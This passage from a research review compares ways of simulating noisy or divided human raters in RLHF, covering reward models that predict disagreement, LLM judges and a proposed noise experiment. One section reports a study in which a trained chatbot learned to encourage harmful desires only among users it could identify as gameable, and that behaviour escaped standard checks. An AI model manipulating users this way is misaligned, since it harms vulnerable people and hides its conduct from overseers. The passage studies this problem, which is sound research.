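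B-Pref doesn't show which kind of error does the most harm at a given rate, because its teachers make errors at different rates. The teachers also share one true reward, so they simulate carelessness, forgetfulness and uncertainty, but not disagreement about what the robot should do. The benchmark therefore has no equivalent of the split pool.

### Reward models that predict disagreement

Some researchers try to represent disagreement in the reward model instead of treating it as noise. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) give each response a mean score r and a standard deviation s, which is larger when people's opinions vary more. The probability that response A beats response B is

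Φ[(r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose A leads by one point. If both standard deviations are 0.5, A wins 92% of comparisons. If both are 2, it wins only 64%. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model could express the second case only by shrinking A's lead, as it does when someone flips labels at random.

Pairwise choices can't fully determine the mean and standard deviation of each response's quality, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. Fang and colleagues therefore add two coarse labels to each response, which record whether its quality passes a low threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If a response has an 84% chance of passing the first and a 50% chance of passing the second, its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation 1. If the chances are 69% and 50%,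 the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

They report better results than earlier reward models on four datasets with divergent preferences, including after PPO and best-of-n. However, the extra labels came from other reward models or language-model judges, so the estimated variance depends partly on those systems' judgements. Variance also doesn't show whether people are all unsure or split into two groups with firm, opposite views. *Diffusion Reward Models* addresses this by learning a distribution of scores. Its predicted distributions had several peaks more often when human ratings were more divided.

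### Can language models reproduce the spread?

A researcher could prompt language models to imitate a varied group of evaluators, as AlpacaFarm did, instead of designing an error model. Recent tests suggest that these simulated evaluators can disagree roughly as much as people do, but about different things.

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested how well models capture the variation in human labels, using 60 experimental set-ups across three tasks. Reasoning learned from verifiable rewards made models worse at this, while simple step-by-step reasoning helped models trained on human feedback. This is a problem for replacing annotators with the latest reasoning models, because training that rewards a single correct answer may lead a model to overlook legitimate alternatives.

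Imitating particular people is also difficult. Chen and colleagues prompted two small models with at most a written profile of an annotator and 50 examples of that person's work. The results were limited and unstable, and training a separate version of the model on each annotator's past work did better. Such training requires many judgements from each person simulated, which removes much of the saving from using a simulator.

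*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares the pattern of disagreement as well as its size. On subjective criteria, language-model judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but their scores differed from people's in a shared direction. The paper argues that adding more judges shouldn't close such a gap. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for example, automatic evaluators chose responses that drew on a user's personal history much more often than the users did. A policy trained on those choices would have a steady incentive to bring up personal details, even if the evaluators disagreed with one another as often as people do.

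### When a policy can recognise its raters

In the split pool, a policy can gain an extra 25 points by treating raters differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model would learn to exploit a similar opportunity. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained chat model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about harmful desires, such as a wish to use drugs. Some users, whom the researchers call gameable, gave positive feedback when the chatbot encouraged these desires, while the others rewarded sound advice. Descriptions of the users' characters contained clues about which users were gameable.

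Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour with them while behaving properly with everyone else. It still did so when the descriptions didn't say that these users were gullible. In further experiments where all users gave gameable feedback, larger models with up to 27 billion parameters also behaved harmfully.

Ordinary checks would easily miss a policy like this. If 2% of users are gameable, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of them. With the same share of gameable users, Williams and colleagues found no difference between the trained model and the original on standard tests of flattery and toxicity.

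Uniform flips cannot create this incentive. Suppose every user rewards good advice and not encouragement, but 2% of ratings are reversed at random. Encouragement then earns a thumbs-up 2% of the time and good advice 98% of the time, whoever the user is. If instead 2% of users reward only encouragement and the rest reward only good advice, the averages are the same, but encouragement always earns a thumbs-up from the gameable 2%. A policy can exploit this difference only if something in the conversation reveals which kind of user it is talking to. Random flips are independent of the conversation, so there is no such clue to learn. A proxy trained on a small dataset might learn a false clue by chance, but more data would tend to remove it.

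The users in this study were language models, and the policy learned from ratings of single conversations rather than from a proxy trained on comparisons. Williams and colleagues also point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its response, so it can use only tricks that work on annotators as a whole. The exception is when annotators judge their own conversations with the model, because what they write can reveal who they are. Leaving recognisable minorities out of a simulator therefore matters much less for anonymous crowdwork than for an assistant that learns from its own users.

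### The case for uniform flips

Uniform flips are easier to implement than these richer simulators, and another team can reproduce them from a single number, the flip rate. They don't favour any kind of response, so an experimenter who sees a policy become verbose or evasive can rule out the added noise as a direct cause. A simulator with separate settings for ability, short-sightedness, ties and minority tastes gives the experimenter many more ways to adjust the result, and few datasets contain the repeated judgements from identified evaluators needed to choose those settings.

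With uniform random label flips, AlpacaFarm's simulated win-rates rose and then fell much as they did with human raters. Its varied pool of simulated annotators did not produce this pattern without the flips. This is only one case, and the flip rate was chosen to produce the decline. But if raters are anonymous and the question is roughly when quality peaks, the reason a proxy's labels conflict may not matter.

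Whether that is true at a given error rate remains untested. There seems to be no published study that compares different structures of label noise at equal rates and measures their effect on over-optimisation. Several come close:

- Tien and colleagues tested four imperfect users, but the probabilistic one mislabelled under 3% of pairs and the random one 10%.
- *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses both uniform flips and flips that are likelier on close calls. It applies them to labels that record which of two preferences is stronger, and its aim is to show that its own method tolerates both.
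- Im and Li analyse random mistakes and uncertainty about close calls side by side. They prove nearly the same guarantee for both at a matching noise rate, apparently because almost all the examples in their mathematical model are about equally hard. But the guarantee doesn't extend to optimised responses.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could take one set of comparisons with gold scores and corrupt 25% of the labels in three ways: at random, mostly on close pairs, and according to a consistent minority preference. They would then train a proxy on each version, run best-of-n well past the peak, and grade the results with the clean gold scores. If the effect of noise depends on how much information the labels retain, quality should peak later with errors on close pairs than with uniform flips. For the minority version, they would also need to grade the responses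 by the minority's standard, because a drop in the majority's score could be a gain for the minority.
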